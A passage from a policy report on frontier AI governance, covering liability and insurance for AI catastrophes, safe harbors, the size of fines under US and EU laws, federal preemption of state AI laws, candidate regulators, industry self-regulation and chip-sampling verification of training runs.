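The calculation requires a jury to estimate the probability of a disaster that has never happened. If the jury put the chance at 1 in 100,000, the award would fall to $1 billion. The US Supreme Court has also held that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the victim's compensation, and here they are 100 times that compensation. But the Court has allowed courts to consider harm that could have happened, so they might still accept Weil's proposal. The method also fails if no smaller accident precedes the disaster.

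Insurance has practical problems too. California and New York generally forbid insurance against punitive damages, so Weil's plan would need a change in the law there. Insurers have no record of AI catastrophes to base prices on, and in 2025 several large ones asked US regulators to let them exclude AI from ordinary business policies. If nobody will sell the required insurance, the requirement effectively bans the activity it covers.

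Speakers at the October event discussed copying the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which requires nuclear operators to insure themselves. Each reactor now has $500 million of private insurance, and all operators share the cost of a larger accident up to a total of about $16 billion. This gives operators a reason to watch one another. But the law caps what they owe, so the public bears the risk of any costs above the cap. A similar cap on AI developers' liability would remove the incentive that Weil wants to create.

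### Safe harbors

A safe harbor protects a developer from some lawsuits if the developer meets set conditions. California's failed SB 813 would have required certification by an outside body. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would instead require disclosure. According to PYMNTS, when doctors, lawyers or other licensed professionals use a product, its developer would get immunity only if it published the main design specifications and a model card, which describes the model. The U.S. Senate text would still let victims sue for fraud or knowing misrepresentation.

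Safe harbors encourage a developer to accept outside checks and make its costs more predictable. But they remove the incentive to fix a danger that the checks miss, and victims lose compensation. Michigan's legislature barred most lawsuits over FDA-approved drugs, then repealed the bar in 2023 after almost three decades. A sensible compromise would protect a verified developer from punitive damages but still make it compensate victims.

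The FRONTIER Act gives verifiers immunity but has no safe harbor for developers. The US House of Representatives text also preserves generally applicable state law, so victims could still sue for negligence.

### Can liability replace detailed rules?

Hawley's principle is "if you break it, you pay for it", according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. He prefers this to rules that AI companies help write. Dean Ball offered a different version in his draft statute, the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, which would rely on the common law and transparency duties and suspend for three years the state rules he calls precautionary.

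The best argument for liability is that developers know more than legislators about how their models fail. It lets developers choose their own precautions, covers dangers that legislators didn't foresee, and doesn't become outdated when the technology changes.

Liability can prevent harm, despite the usual objection that courts act only afterward, because a developer that expects to pay will take care beforehand. A court can also order a company to stop, and Florida is asking for an injunction against developing new models without safeguards that a third party has approved. The more serious problem is that developers may not expect to pay. The economist Steven Shavell argued in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) that regulation is the better tool when an injurer could not pay for the harm or would probably escape a lawsuit. Both conditions fit a biological catastrophe,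 but they fit a break-in by an AI agent much less well, because the developer can usually pay for the damage and the victim can often trace it.

Liability therefore seems able to replace many detailed rules for moderate cyber incidents, but not the rules meant to prevent mass casualties. Much of developers' incentive to prevent such casualties has to come from the threat of a fine.

### What the largest fines would cost

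Consider an invented developer with $50 billion of annual revenue that commits one violation and lets it continue for a year.

| Law | Maximum fine | Cost to this developer | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | $1 million | 0.002% |
| New York RAISE Act | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | $1 million for a first violation | 0.002% |
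| FRONTIER Act as introduced | $1 million per violation per day | $365 million | 0.7% |
| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1.5 billion | 3% |

The FRONTIER Act's maximum daily fine is the same for every company, so it is a much greater threat to a small one. A lab with $100 million in revenue could owe more than three years' revenue for the same violation, though a court could set a lower fine.

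Suppose the developer has promised in its framework to run a safety test that will take another 30 days, and its new model will bring in $10 billion a year, or about $27 million a day. Waiting for the test costs the developer about $820 million in revenue. If it releases the model at once and finishes the test afterwards, the violation lasts 30 days and the fine under the FRONTIER Act is at most $30 million. Even if only a fifth of the revenue is profit, waiting costs about $164 million, more than five times the maximum fine.

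The EU's maximum fine of $1.5 billion would outweigh that profit if the developer thought it had at least an 11% chance of paying it. But the European Commission may impose far less than the maximum.

A developer that releases early also risks lawsuits, lost customers and an injunction under the FRONTIER Act. The delay may cost less than these figures, because some customers will wait. But a fine of $1 million a day is too small to deter a company that earns several times as much each day from breaking the rule. A drafter could fix this by letting courts add the profit from the violation to the fine.

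## Deciding who oversees: states, national agencies, industry or international bodies

A fine deters a developer only if someone finds the violation and brings a case. US politicians disagree about whether state or federal officials should do this. Congress can override state law, which is called preemption. A federal standard can be a ceiling, which overrides stricter state rules, or a floor, which allows them.

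### How the federal attempts narrowed

The first and broadest attempt to block state AI laws was in a budget bill that the House passed in May 2025. It would have barred states from enforcing laws on AI models and systems for ten years, with no federal rules to replace them. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Supporters tried again through the annual defense bill and failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

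President Trump next tried to act without Congress. Executive Order 14365, signed on December 11, 2025, told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. It also denied states with "onerous" AI laws part of their federal broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sought comment on a statement that federal rules implicitly override laws like Colorado's AI Act where the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) replied that neither the president nor the FTC can override state law (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026).

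A state can probably set conditions for the AI models that companies offer there, unless Congress passes a law that prevents it. Two Supreme Court cases about California pork show the difference a federal statute can make. In 2012 the Court struck down California's ban on selling meat from pigs that could not walk, because Congress had reserved the regulation of slaughterhouses to the federal government. In 2023 no federal statute prevented California from banning pork from tightly confined pigs, and the Court allowed the ban even though most of the farms affected were in other states.

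The administration has had some influence even without a statute. Colorado replaced its 2024 law in May 2026, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department. The replacement mainly requires companies to give notice, and EPIC complained that it dropped many important safety and testing requirements. It is unclear how much the lawsuits mattered, since businesses had opposed the old law from the start.

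In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". A draft of the Great American AI Act followed in June, proposing a three-year freeze on state laws "specifically regulating" how companies develop AI models. Bullock expects that courts would have considered a law's effect as well as its wording. If a company could comply with a chatbot law only by retraining its model, a court might have blocked that law too. The draft would also have stopped states from writing new laws on development until about 2030, which Bullock considered a greater loss than losing any existing law.

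The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July, is narrower. Section 9(b) would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits of that risk, and incident reporting. States could still protect children, regulate companies that use AI, and apply general laws such as those on fraud. Public Knowledge opposed the June draft but now supports the bill because of this change, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan.

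Section 9(b) covers fewer subjects than the June freeze, but it has no expiry date. It is also ambiguous about whether it covers existing state laws. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan says the clause targets the California, New York and Illinois laws, but a state could argue that an obligation it imposed before the federal act is not "new".

The other ambiguity is whether the ban on state rules covers smaller developers. In the US House of Representatives text, the ban in section 9 applies to almost any company that trains or owns an AI model, while the federal duties start at 10^26 operations. A court could decide that states may not require a safety plan from a developer just below that threshold, even though the federal act would not require one either. A state could respond that the ban does not apply to smaller developers, because the act defines catastrophic risk as something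 that only a frontier developer's model can pose.

Trahan's November summary would turn the ceiling into a floor. Weaker state laws would give way, and more protective ones would survive.

### The case for one national rule

A developer trains a model once and offers it everywhere, so a state law on training affects the whole country. Texans use the same models as Californians but cannot vote out the California legislators who wrote SB 53. Obernolte and Trahan argued in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* that AI's risks cross state lines, and that a law needs support from both parties to survive a change of government.

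Companies also worry about conflicting rules. Keith reports that Matt Schruers of the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA) gave the example of laws that require a service to verify its users' ages but restrict the personal information it could use to do so. The CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. It has also used its own assumptions to estimate how much preemption would save.

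The best argument for federal oversight is probably that federal agencies are better equipped to do it. Bullock points out that the Illinois law gives no agency explicit power to write rules for auditors, so it relies on phrases such as "generally accepted auditing standards", although hardly any such standards exist for AI. The Commerce Department, by contrast, has decades of experience writing and enforcing technical rules.

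The argument about conflicting rules is much weaker for frontier laws than for AI laws in general. Only three states have passed frontier laws, and their disclosure rules are nearly identical, although Illinois also requires outside audits.

### The case for the states

Utah Republican Doug Fiefia calls the states "laboratories of democracy". The FRONTIER Act supports his point, since its sponsors took much of it from laws that California had already tried. But the comparison is imperfect, because a mistake in California's rules for developers could affect customers everywhere, whereas a state's experiment with school funding stays inside the state. An article in Lawfare warns that badly designed early rules can also entrench the large companies best able to comply. That danger applies to federal rules as well.

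States have also acted while Congress has not. Fiefia's HB 286 would have required safety plans, incident reports, whistleblower protection and plans for protecting children. A Utah House committee approved it without dissent. Broadband Breakfast reports that on February 12 the White House wrote to the state senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", and that the bill then died in the Senate. According to Keith, Fiefia withdrew it. Fiefia won a state senate seat by defeating a sitting Republican senator with 69.5% of the primary vote, and he plans to bring the bill back in 2027. The result doesn't measure support for HB 286, since voters in a local primary consider many issues, but resisting the White House on AI evidently did not prevent him from winning.

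Fiefia would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government, and children's safety, deepfakes and fraud to the states. That is close to the division in section 9(b). He disagrees with the bill's supporters mostly about what should happen until federal rules exist, and who can act if those rules are too weak. Butler says Congress should identify the strongest state protections and match them. Companies would then have little reason to complain about differences between states, and courts could deal with the few direct conflicts that remained.

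### What a floor settles and leaves open

A floor would guarantee that every covered developer has the same minimum duties, including in the 47 states without a frontier law. It would also let states respond to new dangers without waiting for Congress. But someone has to decide whether a state law is "more protective", and that is harder than it sounds. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act as introduced are each stricter on some points:

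| Point of comparison | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act as introduced | Stricter law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for most incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | Federal |
| Theft of model weights that injures nobody | No report | Report | Federal |
| Annual outside audit for large developers | No | Yes | Federal |
| False statements about catastrophic risk | Covers statements in general | Covers only reports on new models | California |
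| Developer with $600 million in yearly revenue and $900 million in AI spending over three years | Must publish a framework | No framework needed | California |

If courts compare the laws as a whole, they might find the federal act more protective overall and strike down SB 53, including its better rule on false statements. If they compare the laws provision by provision, they would keep that rule and strike down California's 15-day deadline.

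Congress dealt with this problem in the federal health-privacy law of 1996, which lets "more stringent" state rules survive. The health department then wrote a regulation that defines the phrase separately for different kinds of rule. The FRONTIER Act could likewise define a more protective law as one that covers more developers, sets a shorter deadline or requires more disclosure. Even then, a stricter rule might not protect people better. For example, if a state required every incident report within an hour, most reports would contain little information.

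A floor also doesn't give companies the single rule that Schruers wants. The Clean Air Act offers a compromise, under which California may set its own emission standards for cars if the federal government grants a waiver. Other states may copy California's standards but not write their own, so carmakers face at most two sets of standards. The arrangement still depends on Washington. In 2025, Congress and President Trump revoked several of California's waivers.

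### The outlook in the new Congress

The June draft was broad enough that up to eight House committees would have had to consider it, so it was split into separate bills. The House Science Committee approved eleven of them in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The FRONTIER Act went mainly to the Energy and Commerce Committee, where Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November, followed by a floor vote on a combined bill in December.

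According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats in November. They can pass a bill in the House without Republican votes. In the Senate they would need four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that end a filibuster, and overriding a veto would take eleven Republican senators and about thirty Republican representatives. Obernolte's support therefore matters even though his party has lost its majority. He has not endorsed Trahan's changes.

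Democrats are also divided among themselves. The leaders of the party's House commission on AI said the June draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue" (Hendrix, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, 2026). Some incoming committee leaders oppose a special panel on AI because it would take over part of their work. On the day Trahan published her summary, two other Democrats and a Republican released an outline of the rival SAFE AI Act (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

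In a survey that Hendrix cites, 65% of Americans and 53% of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI. But Congress can't tell from this general support for regulation which bill to pass. States may well move first, since Democrats took full control of six more state governments.

### Comparing possible overseers

No existing body has all three things an overseer needs: people who understand the models, independence from the companies and from politicians, and the legal power to obtain information and enforce its decisions.

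| Overseer | Expertise | Independence | Power over developers | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department, with CAISI | Model testing; technical standards | Secretary serves at the president's pleasure | Export controls; much more under the FRONTIER Act | Small testing team |
| National Security Agency | Cyberattacks; classified threats | Secretive; answers to the president | Voluntary access to models | Large, but with many other tasks |
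| New federal agency | Would need building | Depends on the statute and the courts | Whatever Congress grants | None yet |
| State offices | Mainly emergencies and finance | Free of the White House | Penalties through the attorney general | Small |
| EU AI Office | Model evaluation; law | Part of the European Commission | Fines, evaluations, market restrictions | More than 125 in 2025, for all its tasks |
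| UK AI Security Institute | Among the best in any government | Government body that needs developers' cooperation | None | More than 100 technical staff in 2025 |
| Cyberspace Administration of China | Mainly content control | Answers to the Communist Party | Can keep a service off the market | National and provincial offices |

The Commerce Department would gain the most from the FRONTIER Act. A new under secretary for AI security would write the rules and license the verifiers. But the commerce secretary would appoint the under secretary and could overrule their advice on emergency orders, so the department's independence would depend heavily on one politician. The June draft would have given CAISI $100 million a year for three years and let it pay experts more than usual. CAISI's authority would then have expired, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption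 of state laws*, which could have made recruitment harder. The sponsors' summary of the FRONTIER Act mentions no money for the under secretary's staff, though Congress could provide it in another bill.

The department would also have conflicting goals. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) assigned CAISI purposes that included accelerating the adoption of AI as well as measuring and reducing its risks to national security. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar double task. Critics argued that it neglected safety to promote nuclear power, and Congress split it in 1974, giving responsibility for safety to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

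The National Security Agency (NSA) knows more than any civilian body about how foreign governments attack computers. It also collects software flaws for its own use. In 2017, attackers used EternalBlue, a tool stolen from the agency, to spread the NotPetya malware. If the NSA oversaw AI developers, it might not always want their customers to repair undisclosed flaws that it could use. Its secrecy would also make it hard for the public to judge its decisions about models.

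A new agency could avoid these conflicts but would take time to build. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010, and it opened a year later without a confirmed director. A statute also may not keep a new agency independent. President Trump removed the FTC's Democratic commissioners in 2025 despite a law meant to protect them, and only two commissioners voted on the preemption statement in 2026.

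State offices can act when the White House does not want to, but they lack expertise. Illinois gave its emergency-management agency a role because the agency deals with disasters, but that experience does little to help it judge whether a company has tested a model properly. New York's financial regulator at least has experience examining complicated companies.

The EU AI Office has the strongest powers of any overseer in the table outside China. It can draw on a scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts, who can formally warn it about a systemic risk. But the office is part of the European Commission, which also wants Europe to catch up in AI. The companies it oversees also keep their engineers and most detailed records largely in the United States.

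Britain's AI Security Institute recruited researchers from leading AI companies and tests models before release, but it cannot force a developer to cooperate or to delay a launch. Developers may share more with the institute because it cannot fine them, but they can also stop sharing.

China's regulators have strong powers, but their approval process can still miss serious risks. A company must register a public chatbot with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and pass a security assessment. Under a 2024 technical standard, developers test models with large sets of questions, and a model must refuse at least 95% of those it should not answer. Much of this testing concerns politically forbidden content, so a model could pass and still help someone attack a power grid. Chinese officials have paid more attention to the risk of losing control of AI since 2025, but the approval system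 was designed mainly for censorship.

Governments can divide these tasks among several bodies. In American aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration regulates airlines and a separate board investigates accidents, partly because the regulator's own mistakes may have contributed to them. Congress could similarly let CAISI test models, another office enforce the law, and a third body investigate serious incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face.

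### Capture and its signs

A regulator is captured when it comes to serve the industry it oversees. The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that this is the normal outcome, because a few companies each have a great deal at stake while millions of people each have only a little. In his data from the early 1930s, American states allowed heavier trucks where farmers owned many trucks and where trucks were less of a threat to railroads.

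Regulators captured by the industry they oversee sometimes regulate too much. Between 1938 and 1978, the US Civil Aeronautics Board admitted no new major airlines, which protected the existing ones from competition. An AI regulator could similarly protect the largest developers by demanding paperwork that only they can afford.

Regulatory capture is hard to prove from a single decision. *Free to Build*, from the newsletter aicentral, repeats reports that an early draft of the June executive order gave the government 90 days to review models, and that the administration shelved it after lobbying by Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. The final order allowed up to 30 days. The companies may have got their way because they had influence, or because they were right that 90 days was too long.

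The Commerce Department faces similar questions over chips. Its agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of smuggling Nvidia chips to China, until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them. The case then went to the Justice Department, according to a New York Times report that Lau and colleagues summarize. House Democrats are examining whether Nvidia holdings associated with Secretary Lutnick's family influenced his decisions. A spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure, and in November it put Megaspeed on a trade blacklist. Nobody has shown impropriety, but the same department would decide when to stop a frontier model, so the suspicion alone could damage trust in its orders.

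A law can make regulatory capture easier to notice by requiring the agency to publish its reasons, its meetings with companies and the later employers of its senior staff. One useful provision of the FRONTIER Act would require the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, to report every year on whether the licensed verifiers were really independent of the industry. The office could also report on the department's independence.

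### Industry as its own overseer

Nuclear power is the best precedent for self-regulation. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, American operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants, rates them and confronts the executives of plants that do badly. Joseph Rees explained in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) that this worked because every operator knew another accident anywhere could ruin them all, and because a government regulator backed the institute. The chemical industry's Responsible Care program had no comparable sanctions in its early years. King and Lenox found in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that its members reduced their pollution more slowly than other chemical companies did.

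The AI industry's arrangements look more like the early chemical program. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. Its members have agreed to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and dangerous capabilities, which is valuable because an attacker blocked by one company may move to another. But the forum does not publish ratings of its members or fine them. The White House Accord has more political weight because the president asked for it, but it has no penalties either.

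Developers do not all want the same kind of government oversight:

- OpenAI favors "reverse federalism", in which Congress would adopt the main rules of the California, New York and Illinois laws and then preempt the states. It also wants a stronger CAISI, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).
- Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025. It said it preferred federal rules but that AI would not wait for agreement in Washington.
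- Meta refused to sign the EU's Code of Practice in July 2025. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, wrote that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act.
- NetChoice, a trade group, broadly supported the June draft but objected to its "aggressive auditing regime" and worried that sharing data would expose trade secrets.

OpenAI's proposal would apply rules nationwide that the company already has to follow in California, and would prevent any state from going further. That serves OpenAI's interests, but it would also benefit people in states with no such law. The main question is whether Congress would update the rules once the states no longer could.

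### Whether companies keep voluntary commitments

Companies have kept some promises and broken others. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues scored sixteen companies on the commitments the Biden administration obtained in 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. Eleven companies scored zero on their promise to protect model weights. The study measured what companies had disclosed, so a company that kept good security private would have scored badly. This is a weakness of the promises as well as the scores, because outsiders could not check whether companies had kept them.

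At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025. Most of the leading American developers did so, though xAI had only a draft. Google released an early version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but did not publish its first safety document for the model until weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments, and Google said it had honored them.

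Companies seem most likely to keep promises that demand little of them. Publishing a framework is easy, and most leading companies have done it. Keeping its pledge to pause could have lost Anthropic its place in the market, and it dropped the pledge when competitors did not follow. The Accord's promises fall in between, because companies can afford an outside auditor, but the auditor may find a problem that is expensive to fix. It is too early to tell whether the signatories have kept these promises, because they have until December 31 to hire their auditors. Even after that, outsiders may not be able to tell unless the audits are published.

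### What needs agreement between countries

A national regulator cannot protect its citizens from a model trained in another country. Under the June draft, federal agencies would have built coalitions with allied governments on research and standards. Such coalitions would help with shared tests, but they would leave out China, the most important other country.

After a summit in September, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents to China and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with another exchange due by November, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026). The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (September 2026) reported that China's statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The two governments had agreed in November 2024 that humans, not AI, should control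 decisions to use nuclear weapons.

An incident channel between two countries could be very useful if an AI agent from one broke into systems in the other, since the victim might otherwise assume that a government had ordered the attack. But the channel works only if the other side answers, and China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023.

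The United Nations General Assembly has created a scientific panel on AI with 40 members, who serve as individuals, not as government representatives. It is to summarize the evidence each year without recommending particular policies. The Assembly appointed the members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. The panel cannot inspect a company or bind a government, but it could give countries without their own testing laboratories evidence that does not come from American or Chinese developers.

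A limit on dangerous training runs would need verification, because each side would fear that the other was cheating. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which had no inspections, and then built the largest biological weapons program in history.

In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed a method for checking how AI models are trained. Each specialized chip would occasionally record a digital fingerprint of the model it was training, and the developer would keep a log of the training run. Inspectors would pick chips at random, check that their fingerprints matched the log, and repeat small parts of the training to confirm that the log was accurate. They could do this in a secure facility that both sides trusted, to keep the developer's data from leaking.

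Random sampling makes such inspections cheaper than they sound. If a share *f* of the declared chips took part in a forbidden run, and inspectors checked *n* chips, the chance of finding at least one would be about

1 − (1 − f)^n

Suppose a country declared a million chips and secretly used 10,000 of them, or 1%, for a training run. Inspectors who checked 300 chips would have a 95% chance of catching it. If the country used only 1,000 chips, inspectors would have to check about 3,000 for the same chance, but the run would take ten times as long. On 1,000 A100 chips, it would take about ten years to reach 10^26 operations, though newer chips are several times faster.

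The method fails if a country hides its chips or rents computing power abroad, and both are realistic possibilities. The Commerce Department issued a rule in November to stop Chinese developers from using restricted chips in overseas data centers, and Nvidia began requiring some foreign cloud companies to verify where its chips were. An agreement would need similar checks that start at the factory and cover China's own chipmakers.

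Negotiators could start with what they can verify. In 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on how many inspections were needed to police underground nuclear tests, so they banned only tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each could detect from a distance. An AI agreement might similarly limit training runs in the largest data centers, whose buildings and power supply are visible from satellites.

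## Checking whether the rules work, and revising them

To find out whether a frontier AI law is working, a legislature has to measure events that happen more often than catastrophes, which are so rare that even many years without one would be little evidence that the law works. It also needs figures from before the law takes effect to compare against, and New York and Illinois have only weeks left to collect them.

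### What to measure

| Measure | Bad reading | How a good reading can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents reported, against those discovered later | Outsiders find many incidents that developers never reported | Nobody may be looking |
| Audit findings acted on | Serious findings stay open from one audit to the next | The auditor may raise only trivial faults |
| Compliance cost per developer | Smaller developers spend a much larger share of their budgets | Developers may be copying standard text |
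| Releases delayed or withheld | Long delays for models with no dangerous abilities | The law may never stop anything |
| Market entry | No new companies cross the threshold, or several stop just below it | New companies may enter only because the law exempts them |

A rise in reported incidents may mean that developers are looking harder, rather than that models are becoming more dangerous. The share of incidents that developers report is more useful. A regulator can estimate it the way biologists count fish, by marking one catch and seeing how many marked fish turn up in the next. Suppose developers report 40 incidents in a year, and victims, auditors and researchers separately find 20, including 10 that developers had reported. Developers reported half of what outsiders found, so they probably reported about half of all incidents, which would put the total at around 80. The total may well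 be higher, because the incidents outsiders notice are often the hardest for a developer to hide.

For audits, the regulator should count serious findings separately and have someone other than the developer confirm that each problem has been fixed. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department would already receive each verifier's opinion on the developer's response, so the department could publish totals without asking companies for more information.

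Market entry is harder to interpret because there are so few frontier developers that one new company changes the rate considerably. Surveys of smaller firms give some indirect evidence. In a survey by The App Association, a trade group, nearly 60% of small European tech companies said that regulations had delayed their products, compared with 44% of small American ones (Jones, 2025, *Europe's AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds*). The difference of about 16 percentage points is a better guide to the effect of European rules than the 60%, though it still relies on companies' own explanations for their delays. Bruegel, a Brussels research institute, points out that Europe's lag in technology is older than its digital rules. In 2003 Europe accounted for 22% of the world's spending on high-tech research, compared with 55% for the United States.

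A legislature can also check whether developers have noticed the law. Mojica-Hanke (2026), in *Studying AI Act Mentions*, searched Hugging Face for explicit references to the EU AI Act and found them still rare. Some developers claimed to comply, some passed responsibility to whoever used their model, and some said the Act did not apply to them. Developers can comply without mentioning the Act, so the scarcity of references is only weak evidence that they are breaking the law. Their disagreement about who is covered, however, suggests that the EU's guidance is unclear.

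### What compliance costs

The EU's main official cost estimate covers "high-risk" systems, the AI Act's term for uses such as hiring and credit scoring. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) puts the cost to their providers at no more than €100 million to €500 million a year, plus about €100 million for verification. These figures come from an assessment made before the Act became law. The Commission acknowledges that it had limited evidence on actual costs because most of the rules did not yet apply.

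The Commission also estimated that costs would rise by 34% if the technical standards that explain the rules were not ready. That figure comes from 44 responses to a survey of companies that had volunteered to comply early. About 40% of those asked gave no estimate, and the Commission's average seems to count them as expecting no increase. Without them, the average is about 57%. The official figure may be too low, but neither number is reliable with so few responses.

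The evidence for American states is worse. Crenshaw (2025), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, cited a Common Sense Institute projection that Colorado's 2024 AI Act would cost the state 40,000 jobs and $7 billion in output. The act never took effect, so nobody can check the projection against what happened. There seems to be no official or academic estimate of what the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws cost. Regulators could get one by asking the few covered developers to record the staff time and fees they spend on each duty, excluding work they would have done anyway.

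### The $600 billion estimate

The largest figure in the American debate comes from CCIA's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025). Trevor Wagener, the trade group's chief economist, estimates that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government $39 billion on contracts and bring in $561 billion of extra tax revenue from 2026 through 2035.

For the contracts, Wagener expects the government to spend $1.3 trillion on professional services over the decade. He assumes that AI makes workers who use it 15% more productive, a figure from CCIA's own research, and that preemption would raise adoption by 20%. He multiplies the two to get a 3% saving. He cites no evidence for the 20%, and the calculation works only if an extra 20 of every 100 workers start using AI. If 40 of every 100 already use it, a 20% increase adds only eight workers, and the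 saving falls to 1.2%, or about $16 billion. The estimate also assumes that contractors pass on all their savings to the government.

The tax figure has a much bigger problem, because Wagener credits preemption with the entire economic gain expected from AI. He starts from a forecast by the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, that AI will make the US economy 1.5% larger by 2035, and he counts 17.3% of the extra output as federal revenue. The forecast comes from *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (Arnon, 2025), which compares an economy with AI to one without it and does not model state law. Wagener's calculation implies that without preemption AI would add nothing to the economy for ten years, though he argues only that state laws would slow adoption.

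A fairer calculation uses Wagener's own yearly figures. If state laws delayed all of AI's economic benefits nationwide by a year, the Treasury would lose about $114 billion over the decade, a fifth of his total. If they reduced the benefits by 1%, it would lose less than $6 billion.

Arnon also made a "very preliminary" estimate that AI as a whole could reduce federal deficits by $400 billion over the same ten years. Deficits depend on spending as well as revenue, so the two figures are not strictly comparable. Still, it would be strange if removing state rules on AI raised more money than AI itself. CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (May 2025) put the savings at up to $269 billion. Six months later, its estimate had more than doubled, mainly because Wagener had switched to a different growth forecast.

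AI's effect on revenue could be larger than Wagener assumes. Yale researchers found that federal revenue in 2030 would hardly change if AI raised growth slowly but would increase by $216 billion if growth were rapid, according to Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (2026). Wagener's figure for that year is $47 billion. But a larger benefit from AI does not show how much of that benefit depends on preemption.

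Even at the top of the Commission's range, compliance and verification under the EU's high-risk rules would cost about €6 billion over ten years, roughly a hundredth of CCIA's figure. CCIA is trying to measure broader losses, including those from products that companies never offer because of regulation. Such losses can be much larger than the cost of paperwork, but Wagener only describes how they might arise and doesn't measure them. His estimate also covers state AI laws of every kind and leaves out their benefits, so it is a poor guide to the FRONTIER Act, which would displace only a few duties.

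### Measured effects on releases

There is better evidence on whether European rules delay models. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* (2026), by the AI policy research group GovAI, examined 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The companies delayed or withheld 11% of these releases in the EU and 7% in the UK, relative to the United States. Meta did so most often, delaying or withholding about 26% of its releases in the EU.

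The researchers tentatively attributed 56 of the 68 cases to regulation, mainly data-protection law. They found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused any delay, but the data end before the Commission could enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models. The study has not been formally peer reviewed, and it relies on public sources for companies' reasons. A company may blame a regulator when its product is not ready, or withhold a product to put pressure on the regulator.

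Euronews (2026) reported the study as showing that data-protection rules were stalling the adoption of AI, but the researchers counted releases, not users. Most of the delays also mattered less than the total suggests, because the EU had to wait for the highest-ranked model of the time only once. Anthropic took 71 days to bring the web version of Claude 3 Opus to the EU, though developers there could build on the model from the first day.

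Delays became less common over time, and GovAI found none for publicly released models in the first five months of 2026. Europeans lost access to Fable 5 in June because of an American export order. To judge whether a delay was worthwhile, a regulator would also have to record what the company changed while it waited. The law did some good if the company spent a month repairing a safeguard, but it wasted the company's time if the month went to waiting for an official to answer a letter.

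### Ways to keep a law current

| Method | Who makes the change | What happens if nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| Agency rulemaking | Officials, within limits set by statute | The old rule stays |
| Scheduled review | Legislature, after a report | The old rule stays |
| Sunset clause | Legislature, before a deadline | The rule expires |
| Code of practice | Experts, companies and officials | The old code stays |

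An agency can usually change a technical rule faster than Congress can pass a statute, but it has to publish a draft and consider comments, and companies can sue. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled that courts should no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute. Congress would therefore have to state plainly what the agency may change, as the FRONTIER Act does for its thresholds.

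Scheduled reviews require officials to revisit a law even when there is no scandal. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the law's main definitions every year from January 2027. The Commission plans to evaluate the AI Act in 2029, which is a long wait in this field. Legislators must also act on a review for it to change anything.

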